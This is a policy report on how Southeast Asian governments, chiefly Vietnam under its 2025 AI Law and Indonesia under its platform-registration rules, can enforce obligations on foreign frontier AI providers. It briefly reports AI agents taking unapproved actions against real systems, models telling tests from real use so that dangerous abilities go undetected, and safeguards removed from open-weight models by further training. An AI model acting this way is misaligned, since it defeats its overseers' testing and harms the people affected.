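# Enforcement Capacity of Southeast Asian States over Foreign Frontier AI

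## How foreign frontier AI reaches Southeast Asia and what enforcement requires

Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to make people and companies follow its rules. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are unusually hard to enforce in Southeast Asia because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, which people in the region use through phone apps, cloud services and local products. A government in the region that wants a model to behave differently has to get the foreign company to change it or act on whoever supplies it locally.

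The region has eleven countries and over 700 million people, and internet penetration passed 73 per cent in 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025). Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste all belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN decides by consensus, cannot fine or bind companies, and has so far offered only voluntary guides on AI. Its members have little in common as administrations. Yearly output per head is above US$80,000 in Singapore and below US$2,000 in Myanmar and Timor-Leste. Indonesia has more than 280 million people and Brunei fewer than half a million. Singapore funds its own AI safety institute, while Myanmar's military has been fighting a civil war since it took power in 2021. Even so, the same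 paper found that the governments share some problems, including poor cybersecurity, a lack of good data and too little capacity to manage AI risks.

### What a frontier model is, and where companies train it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write a letter, read an X-ray and produce computer code, whereas earlier AI software did a single job. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that counted as frontier in early 2025 no longer does. Some legislators have tried to set a fixed threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which California's 2025 law sets at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

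An AI system is a product that a company builds on one or more models for some use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The provider is the company that develops a model or system or puts it on the market. The difference between models and systems matters to regulators because a provider can add a filter to its system for one country fairly cheaply, but retraining the model itself will normally affect users in every country.

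Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by the same experts' estimate, and no company based in Southeast Asia has done it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places in this position in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state in their sample, though its neighbours have no frontier developer either. They write that such a state "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". Training largely settles what a model can do, and every product built on it inherits those abilities. The government where a developer is headquartered can pass a law requiring the company to test a model before release, and can send inspectors if it doubts the results. Officials in Bangkok or Jakarta usually encounter the model only once it is finished and on sale.

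According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres because US rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. They typically leased the space from non-Chinese owners. A host government could in principle question the landlord about the tenant's work, which it could not do with a data centre in Texas. This opportunity may be limited, however. In November 2026 the US government announced that advanced AI chips would need an export licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and that overseas data centres supplying large amounts of computing power to China would need one too. Nvidia then temporarily suspended server shipments to the four countries, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom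 to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

### Five routes to the user

Most people use frontier models through the developer's own app or website. In a mid-2025 survey of internet users aged 16 and over, 42.4 per cent of Filipinos and 48.4 per cent of Malaysians had used ChatGPT in the past month, which put both countries among the world's top six (PhilSTAR Life, *Pinoys among top ChatGPT users in the world*, 2025). Google says that active users of its Gemini app in the region more than doubled in a year, with heavy use in local languages (Mitchell, *Gemini app use in Southeast Asia more than doubles*, 2026). The provider may have no staff or money in the country. An office in Singapore answers to Singapore's courts and is of little help to an official in Vientiane. A government can still resort to access blocking, by ordering local internet companies to cut off the site or pressing app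 stores to remove the app. A law can also require the provider to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the country who legally answers for it.

A bank in Manila that wants a customer-service chatbot will rarely train its own model. Its software sends each customer's question through an application programming interface (API) to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and shows the customer the reply. The bank is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It has a licence, an address and directors in the country, so a regulator can easily find it. Schwab and colleagues found that duties in their twenty jurisdictions mostly fall on actors like the bank: deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that already had a supervisor. But the bank cannot inspect the model itself. It can only write instructions for it, filter the replies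 or cancel the contract. The provider can update the model on its own schedule, and the bank's customers may never learn whose model answered them.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also sell access to models, sometimes from data centres inside the region. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, named Microsoft and Google as the companies behind the next wave of AI computing capacity in Malaysia. Two new data centres in Johor gave Alibaba its largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). Malaysian officials can therefore deal with a local business that has land, power connections and expensive machinery in the country. Their leverage is limited because the cloud company may be selling a model that another company made and that it has no right to alter.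 Data centres also give leverage only to the country that hosts them. A firm in Phnom Penh can buy the same service over the internet, but the Cambodian government has no local data centre to inspect.

Social networks, messaging apps, search engines and office software now come with AI assistants, so a person may use a frontier model without choosing one. Half of Indonesians are active on X each month, according to Branding in Asia's *Internet Users Top 6 Billion, Social Media Becomes a 'Supermajority'*, and X includes Grok, the chatbot that Indonesia blocked in 2026. In these cases the regulator can go to the platform, which may already have a government registration, local advertisers and years of correspondence with the ministry about illegal posts. Internet providers can block a whole platform, but they generally cannot remove one feature from it, which only the platform can do.

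Regulators have the least control over open-weight models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. Local developers build on such models. For example, SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of language models for the region's languages, has switched its base from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen (Ho, 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are released, the original developer cannot take them back or see who uses them, and a fix works only if the people running copies choose to install it. The framework adds that users can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Its contributors include staff of Z.AI,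 a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

When someone runs a copy of an open-weight model, that person is the one a regulator can reach. The largest models need substantial computing power and technical skill, so a regulator can narrow the search to firms, universities and agencies that have both. This doesn't help find someone running a small model on a laptop. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a government persuades a provider to keep some cyber capability out of its paid service, a downloadable model may offer the same capability within the year.

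One model can also reach users by several routes at once. Alibaba offers Qwen as a chatbot, sells access to it through its cloud business and gives away the weights of many versions, so an order that blocks one route leaves the others open.

### The five steps of enforcement

To make a provider change something, a government must have authority over the provider, know what the model does, issue an order, be able to penalize refusal, and check that the provider complied.

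Suppose a popular foreign chatbot often recommends ibuprofen when people ask, in Indonesian, about a high fever and aching joints. Dengue is common in Indonesia, and doctors advise dengue patients against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding. Such a failure is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* lists misleading advice among the failures of current systems and notes that these systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, so the same chatbot might well give the right answer in English.

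Without authority over the provider, the health ministry's letter is only a request. Authority requires a law that covers companies with no office in Indonesia and someone on whom officials can serve papers. The ministry also needs to know how often the chatbot gives the dangerous answer, which a single screenshot cannot show. Because the chatbot's replies vary, the ministry has to ask the question many times, in several wordings and perhaps in Javanese too. Only the provider's records show how many real patients received the answer. Without repeated testing, the ministry risks sending a complaint that the provider's engineers cannot reproduce.

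Some agency must then have the power to issue an order, and the order must require something the provider can do, such as showing a dengue warning on every fever question within a week. A ministry with good evidence but no such power can only warn the public. Without a penalty, compliance depends on the provider's goodwill. A fine works when the company has money in Indonesia or wants to keep doing business there. Blocking the chatbot needs no cooperation from abroad, but it cuts off people who use it for schoolwork.

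Ministries can easily forget to retest a model after the provider reports a fix. A provider can correct the exact sentences in the complaint while a slightly different question still produces the old answer, and the next version of the model can bring the fault back. Without a retest, the ministry closes the case with only the company's word that the fault is fixed.

Where enforcement is weakest depends on how the model reaches its users. If a Jakarta hospital runs a chatbot through an API, Indonesian regulators can easily establish authority over the hospital and penalise it, because it holds an Indonesian licence. But the hospital cannot retrain the model, so it will probably add a filter or switch the chatbot off. If a clinic runs a downloaded copy of the model, the provider cannot repair that copy, even if it is willing to.

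### Harms in the output and risks that only testing reveals

Illegal images and fraud leave evidence in the country where they cause harm. The victim has the picture or message, so the police can act without knowing anything about the model that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report* treats the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, though figures on how common it is remain limited. Existing law fits these cases fairly well. In the rules that Schwab and colleagues collected, prohibitions on what people do with a system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what the system can do. The drawback, as they point out, is that enforcement begins only after harm has occurred.

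Other risks go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. By the end of that year, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were already outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and had begun to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years' experience. An ordinary user in Cebu or Da Nang would not notice any of this. It can be just as hard for outsiders to see when models fail to follow instructions. In July 2026 AISI disclosed nineteen events, over ten test runs, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took unapproved actions against real systems and people.

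Testing for such things takes specialists. Some questions require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and only the provider can supply that for a closed model. The results are also less certain evidence than a seized image, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and a dangerous ability can go undetected. The dengue advice falls between the two kinds of problem. It appears in plain text on a patient's phone, but a single patient cannot tell that it is wrong or that thousands of others received it.

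A government must know about a hidden risk before it can take any of the other steps, and the office that has this knowledge is often not the one with the power to act. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a safety institute or similar public body that tests advanced models. Almost all of these bodies lack the power to act on what they find, though the European Union's AI Office has enforcement powers.

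## AI laws that claim authority over foreign providers

An AI statute can give officials the power to act on test results. Among Southeast Asia's larger states, Vietnam has gone furthest in writing one. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Thailand and Malaysia are still working on their statutes, while Indonesia has drafted two presidential regulations instead.

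Two later instruments add detail to the Vietnamese law. The government issued Decree 142 on 30 April 2026, and it took effect the next day. It contains the procedures for classifying AI systems and reporting accidents. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, is the Prime Minister's list of 46 high-risk AI systems.

### Whom Vietnam's law covers

Article 2 of the law, as translated by the government news service VGP in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies to foreign organisations "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam". Article 1 counts research, development, provision, deployment and use as such activities, and exempts those dedicated solely to defence, security and cipher work. A foreign company with a Hanoi office and Vietnamese customers is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether the law covers one that serves Vietnamese subscribers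 from California. Decree 142 has similar wording, and the Japanese law firm Atsumi & Sakai notes in *Key Highlights of the Decree Implementing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the decree does not expressly settle whether direct supply from abroad counts.

An earlier draft of Vietnam's AI law, the National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 10 October, extended state management to AI activities carried out in Vietnam or affecting users and organisations there. Article 1 of the enacted law omits this wording, so a foreign company could argue that the Assembly narrowed the law on purpose. The government could reasonably reply that Article 14 requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in Vietnam, which would make little sense if the law covered only companies already established there. This argument is weaker for other systems,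 because Article 14 deals with high-risk ones.

The law also splits the usual role of "provider" in two. A "developer" designs, builds, trains or fine-tunes a model or system and directly controls its methods, training data or parameters. A "provider" puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, regardless of who built it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. If a Vietnamese start-up sells an app that runs on an OpenAI model, the start-up is the provider and OpenAI is only the developer.

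Most of the law's duties fall on providers and deployers, while developers are responsible mainly when accidents happen. After a serious accident, developers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. A deployer that has compensated a victim may seek reimbursement from the developer.

### Risk classes and the duties attached to them

Providers classify their own systems before launch. Systems on the Prime Minister's list are high-risk. Those off the list are medium-risk if they could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. All others are low-risk. Atsumi & Sakai consider the medium-risk test broad and poorly defined, and expect it to need case-by-case judgement on matters such as impersonation and direct contact with users. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins writes in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance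 with New Guiding Decree* (2026) that office-support tools and systems for internal use may fall outside it.

The provider of a medium- or high-risk system writes a dossier on the system's purpose, users, main input data and risk controls, then notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology through a national online portal. The portal automatically issues an identification code, and no official approves anything at this stage. The ministry is to offer an electronic classification tool, but Index.vn reported that companies need not use it and that it creates no approval procedure. The provider is legally responsible for classifying the system accurately. If inspectors find a discrepancy or a dishonest declaration, they can demand a new classification or more documents, or temporarily suspend the system.

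High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A few of these systems need a certificate from a recognised outside body. Providers of the rest may do the assessment themselves or hire an assessor.

| Class | Before launch | Inspection afterwards | What a foreign provider needs in Vietnam |
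|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, outside certificate compulsory (6 listed systems) | Dossier, notification, certificate from a recognised body | Periodic, and on signs of a violation | Commercial presence or authorised representative |
| Other high-risk (40 listed systems) | Dossier, notification, self-assessment or hired assessor | Periodic, and on signs of a violation | Legal contact point |
| Medium-risk | Dossier, notification | Reports, random samples or independent assessment | Nothing specified |
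| Low-risk | Self-classification only | After incidents or complaints, or where safety requires it | Nothing specified |

This design puts little burden on companies or on a ministry with few specialists, but most of what the ministry knows about a system will be what the provider chose to write down. Article 28 lets inspectors demand technical dossiers, system logs and training data when they investigate a violation or an accident. Under Decree 142, however, a dossier need only contain information that the provider lawfully holds and controls, and generally need not include source code, model parameters or raw training data. A start-up that rents a model through an API knows little about how the developer trained it, so its dossier will contain little about the training.

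Incident reporting covers all three classes. A serious incident is one that causes, or risks causing, significant harm to life, health, property, human rights, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, or that disrupts critical information systems. The first report is due within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise, with a follow-up within 15 days. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that these deadlines are looser than those the ministry first proposed. If nobody can contact the provider, the deployer has to report.

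Many of these duties are not yet due. Providers and deployers of systems that were running before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Decision 33 sets the same two deadlines for listed systems running before 15 August 2026, and gives those launched in the following six months until 1 March 2027. Before these deadlines, the authorities can still suspend a system they judge likely to cause serious harm.

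### When a foreign provider needs someone in Vietnam

Article 14 requires a foreign provider of any high-risk system to have a legal point of contact in Vietnam. If the system must also be certified by an outside body, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

These arrangements probably give officials quite different leverage over a company. A branch may have staff, a bank account and a lease, while a contact point might only be a law firm that forwards letters. The law defines none of the three arrangements. Decree 142 did not clarify the rule, and Tilleke & Gibbins said this left its application to cross-border services uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the ministry's February 2026 draft of the decree went further, with a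 local-operations requirement for foreign AI providers, but that the signed version left it out.

Decision 33 then applied the stronger duty to few systems. Its full text, reproduced in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), requires an outside certificate for only six of the 46 listed systems. Four are government systems that make decisions about ethnic policy, benefits and budgets or classify people by ethnicity or religion. Another is a robot that treats patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and the last identifies people biometrically for public-interest lawsuits. Offering a frontier chatbot does not in itself require a developer to have a representative in Vietnam.

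The other 40 entries have almost as little to do with the products most people use. Twenty-five of the 46 concern aircraft or airports, including software that assigns boarding gates. Many entries apply only where no human reviews the output. For example, a bank's credit model is high-risk only if it makes the final decision on loans above a State Bank threshold without a credit officer's independent approval. A bank can therefore keep its model off the list by having an officer approve each loan, even if the officer almost always follows the model.

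One education entry comes closer to covering general chatbots. It applies to systems that supply self-study content in line with the school curriculum, draw on uncontrolled data sources, and operate at a scale large enough to affect learners widely. A foreign chatbot with a study mode for Vietnamese pupils might meet all three conditions, and its provider would then have to assess the system and name a contact point. But the provider first judges whether the entry applies, and it has a strong incentive to decide that a general-purpose assistant is not a curriculum tool.

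### A class for systems but not for models

Classification under Article 6 of Decree 142 covers AI systems but not AI models, unless a model is a component of a particular system. Nam Dương reproduces the rule in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, published in the newspaper Lao Động.

As a result, GPT-6 and Qwen have no risk class of their own in Vietnam. Each company that builds on a model classifies its own product, so the same model can be used in a low-risk translation app and a high-risk exam grader. This is sensible for harms that depend on use, because a grading error matters more than a mistranslated menu, and the company selling the exam grader knows what it is for.

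The rule works badly for risks that come from the model itself. If a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, it has that ability whichever app the novice uses, and no entry in Decision 33 mentions it. Nobody has to report dangerous-capability test results to the ministry before the model becomes available in Vietnam. The European Union's AI Act, which has some terms similar to those in the Vietnamese law, places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, including testing the most capable ones. Vietnamese officials have only the general prohibitions in Article 7 and the incident rules, which apply after something has gone wrong or someone has set out to do harm.

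The ministry will also learn about a fault in a model piecemeal. If thirty Vietnamese products run on one foreign model and an update makes all of them worse at medical questions in Vietnamese, the ministry may receive thirty incident reports, each from a different firm about its own product. It would have to work out for itself that they share a cause.

### A public chatbot and a hospital tool

If a foreign company offered the chatbot that recommends ibuprofen to people with dengue symptoms directly to the Vietnamese public, it would be both developer and provider. The law would apply if officials accepted that serving Vietnamese users is an AI activity "in Viet Nam". The chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so it would be medium- or low-risk, and the provider would decide which. The company could declare it low-risk, reasoning that a chatbot labelled as AI confuses nobody, and would then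 not have to notify the ministry. It would not need a contact point in either class.

The advice could still count as a serious incident, since the definition includes events that risk significant harm to health. The provider would then have to correct the fault and notify the authorities, and the ministry could order it to suspend the chatbot regardless of risk class. But a provider that started before March 2026 can argue that most of its duties begin only in March 2027, and the ministry has no one in the country on whom to serve the order. If the company ignores the order, officials can only block access or apply the pressure they already use on foreign platforms under separate decrees.

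A software firm in Ho Chi Minh City might sell a hospital a tool that uses the same foreign model, through an API, to read a patient's symptoms and suggest a diagnosis to the doctor. The software firm is the provider, the hospital the deployer and the foreign company the developer. Officials can easily find the first two. Yet this tool is not high-risk either, because both healthcare entries in Decision 33 concern robots that take part in surgery or treat the patient's body. If the doctors know they are using AI, the firm can probably classify the tool as low-risk.

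If the tool makes a dangerous recommendation, the hospital must record and report the incident, and the firm must fix or withdraw the tool. Only the foreign company can correct the model itself, and Article 12 requires it, as the developer, to apply technical measures. This is the law's clearest claim on a developer whose name is not on the product. As with the chatbot, it is uncertain whether the company is "participating" in Vietnamese AI activity when it answers API calls from a Vietnamese customer.

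The law provides two ways to tighten control over such tools. Article 6 allows ministries to write stricter safety rules for their own sectors, so the health ministry could cover diagnostic software without waiting for a new list. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors, as listed by the Prime Minister, to run on national infrastructure. A hospital could move an open-weight model onto Vietnamese servers without permission, but would need the developer's agreement to move a closed one.

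### Penalties

Vietnam's AI law, as enacted, sets no fine amounts, although some accounts describe penalties based on a company's global revenue, as in the EU's AI Act. Article 29 provides for administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and compensation according to the seriousness of the violation, and leaves the government to set out the administrative sanctions. Decree 142 did not do so. AesirX's *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, states that the decree has no schedule of fines.

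A separate decree, which sets fines for violations in the digital technology industry, has added to the confusion. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports that the fines will apply from 22 December 2026 and reach at most VND 200 million, less than US$8,000. LuatVietnam's *Digital technology violators might face fines of up to VND 200 million* describes the offences in the draft, which include forging documents to obtain investment incentives, mismanaging technology zones and trading in banned second-hand equipment. None is a breach of the AI Law. Baker McKenzie explains that the AI Law also replaced the general AI provisions of the digital technology statute, so Decree 401 probably does not cover a chatbot provider that misclassifies its system. Even if it does, a fine of US$8,000 will not change a frontier developer's behaviour.

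Suspension is a more serious threat than the fine because losing access to Vietnamese users costs a company more, though how much more depends on what it earns in Vietnam. Officials can suspend a system if its provider classified it dishonestly, after a serious incident, or during the transition period if they expect serious harm.

Liability for damages falls mostly on local firms. When a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, Article 29 makes the deployer pay the victim first. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) mentions strict liability "even when the provider is fully compliant", which could suggest that the provider pays. The deployer may seek reimbursement from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them, and a bank or hospital buying access to a frontier model will usually have accepted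 the developer's standard terms.

Police powers are developing separately from the AI Law. In May 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed tougher sanctions for creating and spreading fake AI images and misinformation, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). Such sanctions are easiest to apply to people in Vietnam, and they may well produce more cases than the AI Law.

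### The request for an 18-month moratorium

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade body whose members include some of the largest technology companies, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. The software industry group BSA made a milder request for a longer consultation, saying that two of the implementing documents appeared rushed and that companies would not have enough time to comply if the documents took effect on 1 March 2026.

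The companies had reason to complain about the pace. Version 2.0 of the draft law, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 6 October 2025. Version 5.0 followed four days later, and the Assembly voted two months after that. When the law took effect, there was no decree and no high-risk list. By early June 2026 the portal through which companies had to notify the ministry had not opened, and Tilleke & Gibbins found that the government had announced no formal alternative, so a company could have had a duty to notify in May and no way to do it. According to *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), by the Vietnamese law firm VCI Legal, it was also unclear which bodies were licensed to certify high-risk systems. The firm advised clients that the duty to label AI-made content applied immediately.

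The government had already granted much of what the industry wanted. An eighteen-month moratorium from 1 March 2026 would have ended on 1 September 2027, which was already the deadline for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance. Other existing systems got a year. The final decree also dropped the local-operations rule and relaxed the incident deadlines. A general moratorium would mainly have added a pause in the requirements for new products and accident reports. The ministry needs accident reports most, because it has no other regular source of information about how foreign models fail in Vietnamese. Companies can also report failures without a certification industry.

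There is therefore a good case for delaying dossiers and certificates, which depend on institutions that Vietnam had yet to build, but a weak one for delaying incident reports, which companies could email until the portal opens.

### Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia

Thailand has been working on an AI law longer than Vietnam but still has not passed one. After earlier drafts in 2022 and 2023, its Electronic Transactions Development Agency released new principles for comment in 2025. Under these, regulators in each sector would decide which uses are high-risk, and foreign providers of high-risk systems would have to appoint a legal representative in the country. That would be a stronger claim of authority than Vietnam's, which requires only a contact point for most high-risk systems. But it would apply only in sectors whose regulators had drawn up a list of high-risk uses.

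Malaysia's AI Governance Bill is due in Parliament in early 2027. If it put duties on companies that sell access to models as well as on those that make them, it would apply to the foreign cloud companies with data centres in Johor. If it instead follows Vietnam in classifying only finished systems, Malaysia will leave most of its leverage over those companies unused.

Indonesia has prepared one presidential regulation setting out a national AI roadmap and another on AI ethics. A presidential regulation is quicker to make than a statute because the House of Representatives does not vote on it. But it ranks lower and cannot impose criminal penalties, which a 2011 law on legislation allows only in statutes and regional regulations. The president can use the two regulations to assign work to ministries and guide their later rules. Officials' authority over foreign chatbots still depends on general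 laws about online services, including a requirement that foreign services register.

### Whether a statute is a good measure of capacity

Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar who has compared AI laws across ASEAN, argues that having an AI statute is a poor measure of a state's capacity to govern AI. Vietnam is a useful test of this claim because ranking states by their AI statutes would put it ahead of Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore.

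Much of the Vietnamese record supports Liu. The statute covers foreign companies in general terms, but counting it alone would miss its limits in practice. Its implementing rules limit the duty to appoint a representative to six kinds of system that frontier developers do not sell, and there is no clear fine for breaking it. In the statute's first months, companies could not file the notifications it requires.

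States without AI statutes have also acted. Indonesia blocked Grok in 2026 using rules written for websites and apps. Singapore has no general AI law, but other statutes let officials give orders to online platforms. In these three countries, the willingness and ability to act against a foreign service do not depend on having an AI law. Three countries are a small sample, though, and blocking a service is cruder than getting a company to repair a model, so the comparison only modestly supports Liu's view.

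The argument is less convincing when applied to one country over time. The law gave Vietnamese officials a right to incident reports and system logs, and the power to suspend any AI system after a serious accident. A deployer facing liability for a high-risk system also has a reason to ask its foreign supplier for better terms. Filling gaps in an existing law is also easier than starting without one. The Vietnamese government can set fines, define a contact point or add diagnostic software to the high-risk list by decree or decision, and it issued Decree 142 and Decision 33 within four months of the law taking effect. Thai officials would first need the statute they have been drafting since 2022.

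## Registration and blocking in Indonesia, and the Grok bans of 2026

Indonesia can act against a foreign chatbot without an AI statute because Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 (MR5) requires almost every online service with Indonesian users to register and lets the government block those that refuse. Officials wrote MR5 for social networks, online shops and games, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics until 2024, enforces it.

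### Who must register

MR5 applies to private electronic system operators, or PSEs in the Indonesian abbreviation. Article 2 of the Ministry of Communication and Informatics' *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5* (2020) covers anyone who runs a website or app for selling goods, moving money, sending paid digital content, carrying messages, searching for information or processing personal data in services to the public. The article does not list AI, but a chatbot that answers questions in text and images and charges some users fits several of these categories.

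Article 4 of MR5 extends the duty to register to companies established abroad if they provide a service in Indonesia, do business there, or run a system that people use there. Vietnam's AI Law is unclear about whether it covers such companies. Under MR5, a California company with no Indonesian office or employees must register before Indonesians start using its service. Officials still have to make the company comply, but the rule clearly covers it.

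Registration is free. A foreign operator submits its identity, the name of the person in charge, a sworn Indonesian translation of its incorporation documents, a description of the system and the personal data it processes, the number of its Indonesian users, and the value of their transactions. The user and transaction figures would be useful to the ministry because few AI providers publish them by country.

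### What the state may demand from a registered company

The registration form includes a promise to give the authorities access to the company's systems and data. The company must also appoint a contact person who lives in Indonesia and answer access requests within five calendar days.

Ministries supervising a service can ask for access if they state their legal authority, their purpose and the kind of data they want. The police can ask for data when investigating a crime that carries at least two years in prison. They need a court order for the content of communications and for sensitive data such as health records, but not for a subscriber's identity or for traffic data, which shows who connected to what and when. Chatbot conversations would probably count as content.

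One provision in Article 29 could help a regulator find out how a model behaves. An operator can satisfy a request for system access by handing over the results of an inspection or audit whose scope the ministry sets. In principle, the health ministry could ask a provider to test its chatbot's medical answers in Indonesian. But the ministry would have to know what to ask for, and the provider could run the test itself.

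MR5 is more lenient with cloud companies. Its takedown procedure does not apply to them, and they must open their systems to the police only in emergencies such as terrorism or a threat to life. If they refuse, the ministry can warn them or revoke their registration. The penalties for refusing do not include blocking, although a company that lost its registration might then be blocked for being unregistered. A firm that sells Indonesian banks access to a frontier model is therefore harder to threaten than one that offers a chatbot built on the same model.

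### From warning to block

Article 7 allows the minister to block an unregistered operator without warning. An operator that has registered but filed wrong or outdated information gets a written warning, then a temporary suspension, and then a block if it does not respond within seven days. In practice, the ministry also writes to unregistered companies first, often more than once.

A registered operator can still face a block over content. Article 9 requires it to ensure that its system neither contains nor helps to spread prohibited material, which includes anything illegal and anything that causes "community anxiety". A company has 24 hours to comply with a removal order from the ministry, or four if the material involves terrorism, child pornography or content that unsettles the public. An operator that has fixed the problem can apply for what MR5 calls normalisation. The ministry must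 act on a complete application within 48 hours, and may refuse if it has already blocked the service more than three times.

### How a block works, and how people get round it

When someone opens a website, their device first uses a domain name system (DNS) server to look up the numerical address for the site's name, such as grok.com. Internet providers normally run these servers for their customers. The ministry keeps a central blocklist, and when a customer requests a listed name, the provider's server returns the address of a warning page instead, which is a quick and inexpensive way to block a site. MR5 requires providers to carry out the minister's blocks and to show such a page.

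Providers can also block a site's numerical address, which is harder to get around but can cut off unrelated sites that share it. Many sites share addresses at Cloudflare, a US company that sits between websites and their visitors. The ministry found that more than 76 per cent of some 10,000 blocked gambling sites used Cloudflare to hide their addresses, according to The Jakarta Post's *Cloudflare services may be blocked, govt warns* (2025). Blocking all of Cloudflare's addresses would have stopped those sites along with many lawful ones.

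The ministry can also ask app stores to block an app, as it did in 2024 when it asked Apple and Google to block the Chinese shopping app Temu. Removal stops new downloads but leaves the app on phones that already have it. MR5 does not mention app stores, so the government relies on the two American companies to do as it asks.

Users can often get round a DNS block by switching to another DNS server, preferably one that encrypts requests, because some internet providers intercept unencrypted ones. A virtual private network (VPN) also defeats most other blocks by sending traffic through a server in another country, so that the local provider sees only a connection to the VPN. Either takes a few minutes to set up. Cloudflare's free app, 1.1.1.1 + WARP, encrypts both DNS requests and traffic, and the ministry has demanded that Cloudflare register it.

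Blocks still have some effect. Most people who lose access to a chatbot will probably switch to a rival, and the blocked provider will lose their subscriptions and attention. But the people most willing to install a VPN are those who badly want the service, including some who were misusing it. Blocking a chatbot's website also doesn't stop software that calls the same model through an API, because the API uses a different domain name.

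### The blocks of July 2022

The ministry first used MR5 on a large scale in July 2022. It had originally given companies until May 2021 to register, but postponed the deadline because its registration system was not ready, and eventually set it for 20 July 2022. Meta, TikTok and Netflix registered around that date. Google and hundreds of others, including Indonesian banks, had to file by hand, and the ministry gave them another month, according to Antara's *Kewajiban pendaftaran PSE, Google, FB, Twitter diberi waktu sebulan*.

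On 30 July the ministry blocked several services whose owners had not registered, including PayPal, Yahoo, the game shops Steam and Epic Games, and the online games Dota 2 and Counter-Strike. Freelancers paid through PayPal could not get to their money, and players lost access to games they had bought. The hashtag #BlokirKominfo, which means "block Kominfo" after the ministry's short name at the time, spread on Twitter. A day later the ministry reopened PayPal for five working days so people could withdraw their balances.

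Valve, which owns Steam and both games, registered within days, and so did Yahoo. The ministry restored their services on 2 August, and PayPal registered the same week. Companies that earn money from Indonesians will respond to a block. But the ministry asked only for free registration, which costs far less than changing a model. Its retreat over PayPal also suggests it will struggle to maintain a block that hurts Indonesians more than the company.

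### The letters to OpenAI and 24 others

Since then the ministry has usually pursued unregistered operators in batches. In March 2024 it warned six online travel agents, including Airbnb and Booking.com (DataGuidance, *Kominfo issues warning letters to six online travel agents*, 2024). In 2025 it wrote to 36 operators, and all but seven had complied by 17 June (VOI, *Komdigi Returns To Commemorating 7 PSEs That Have Not Fulfilled Registration Obligations*, 2025). Most companies seem to register once they receive a letter.

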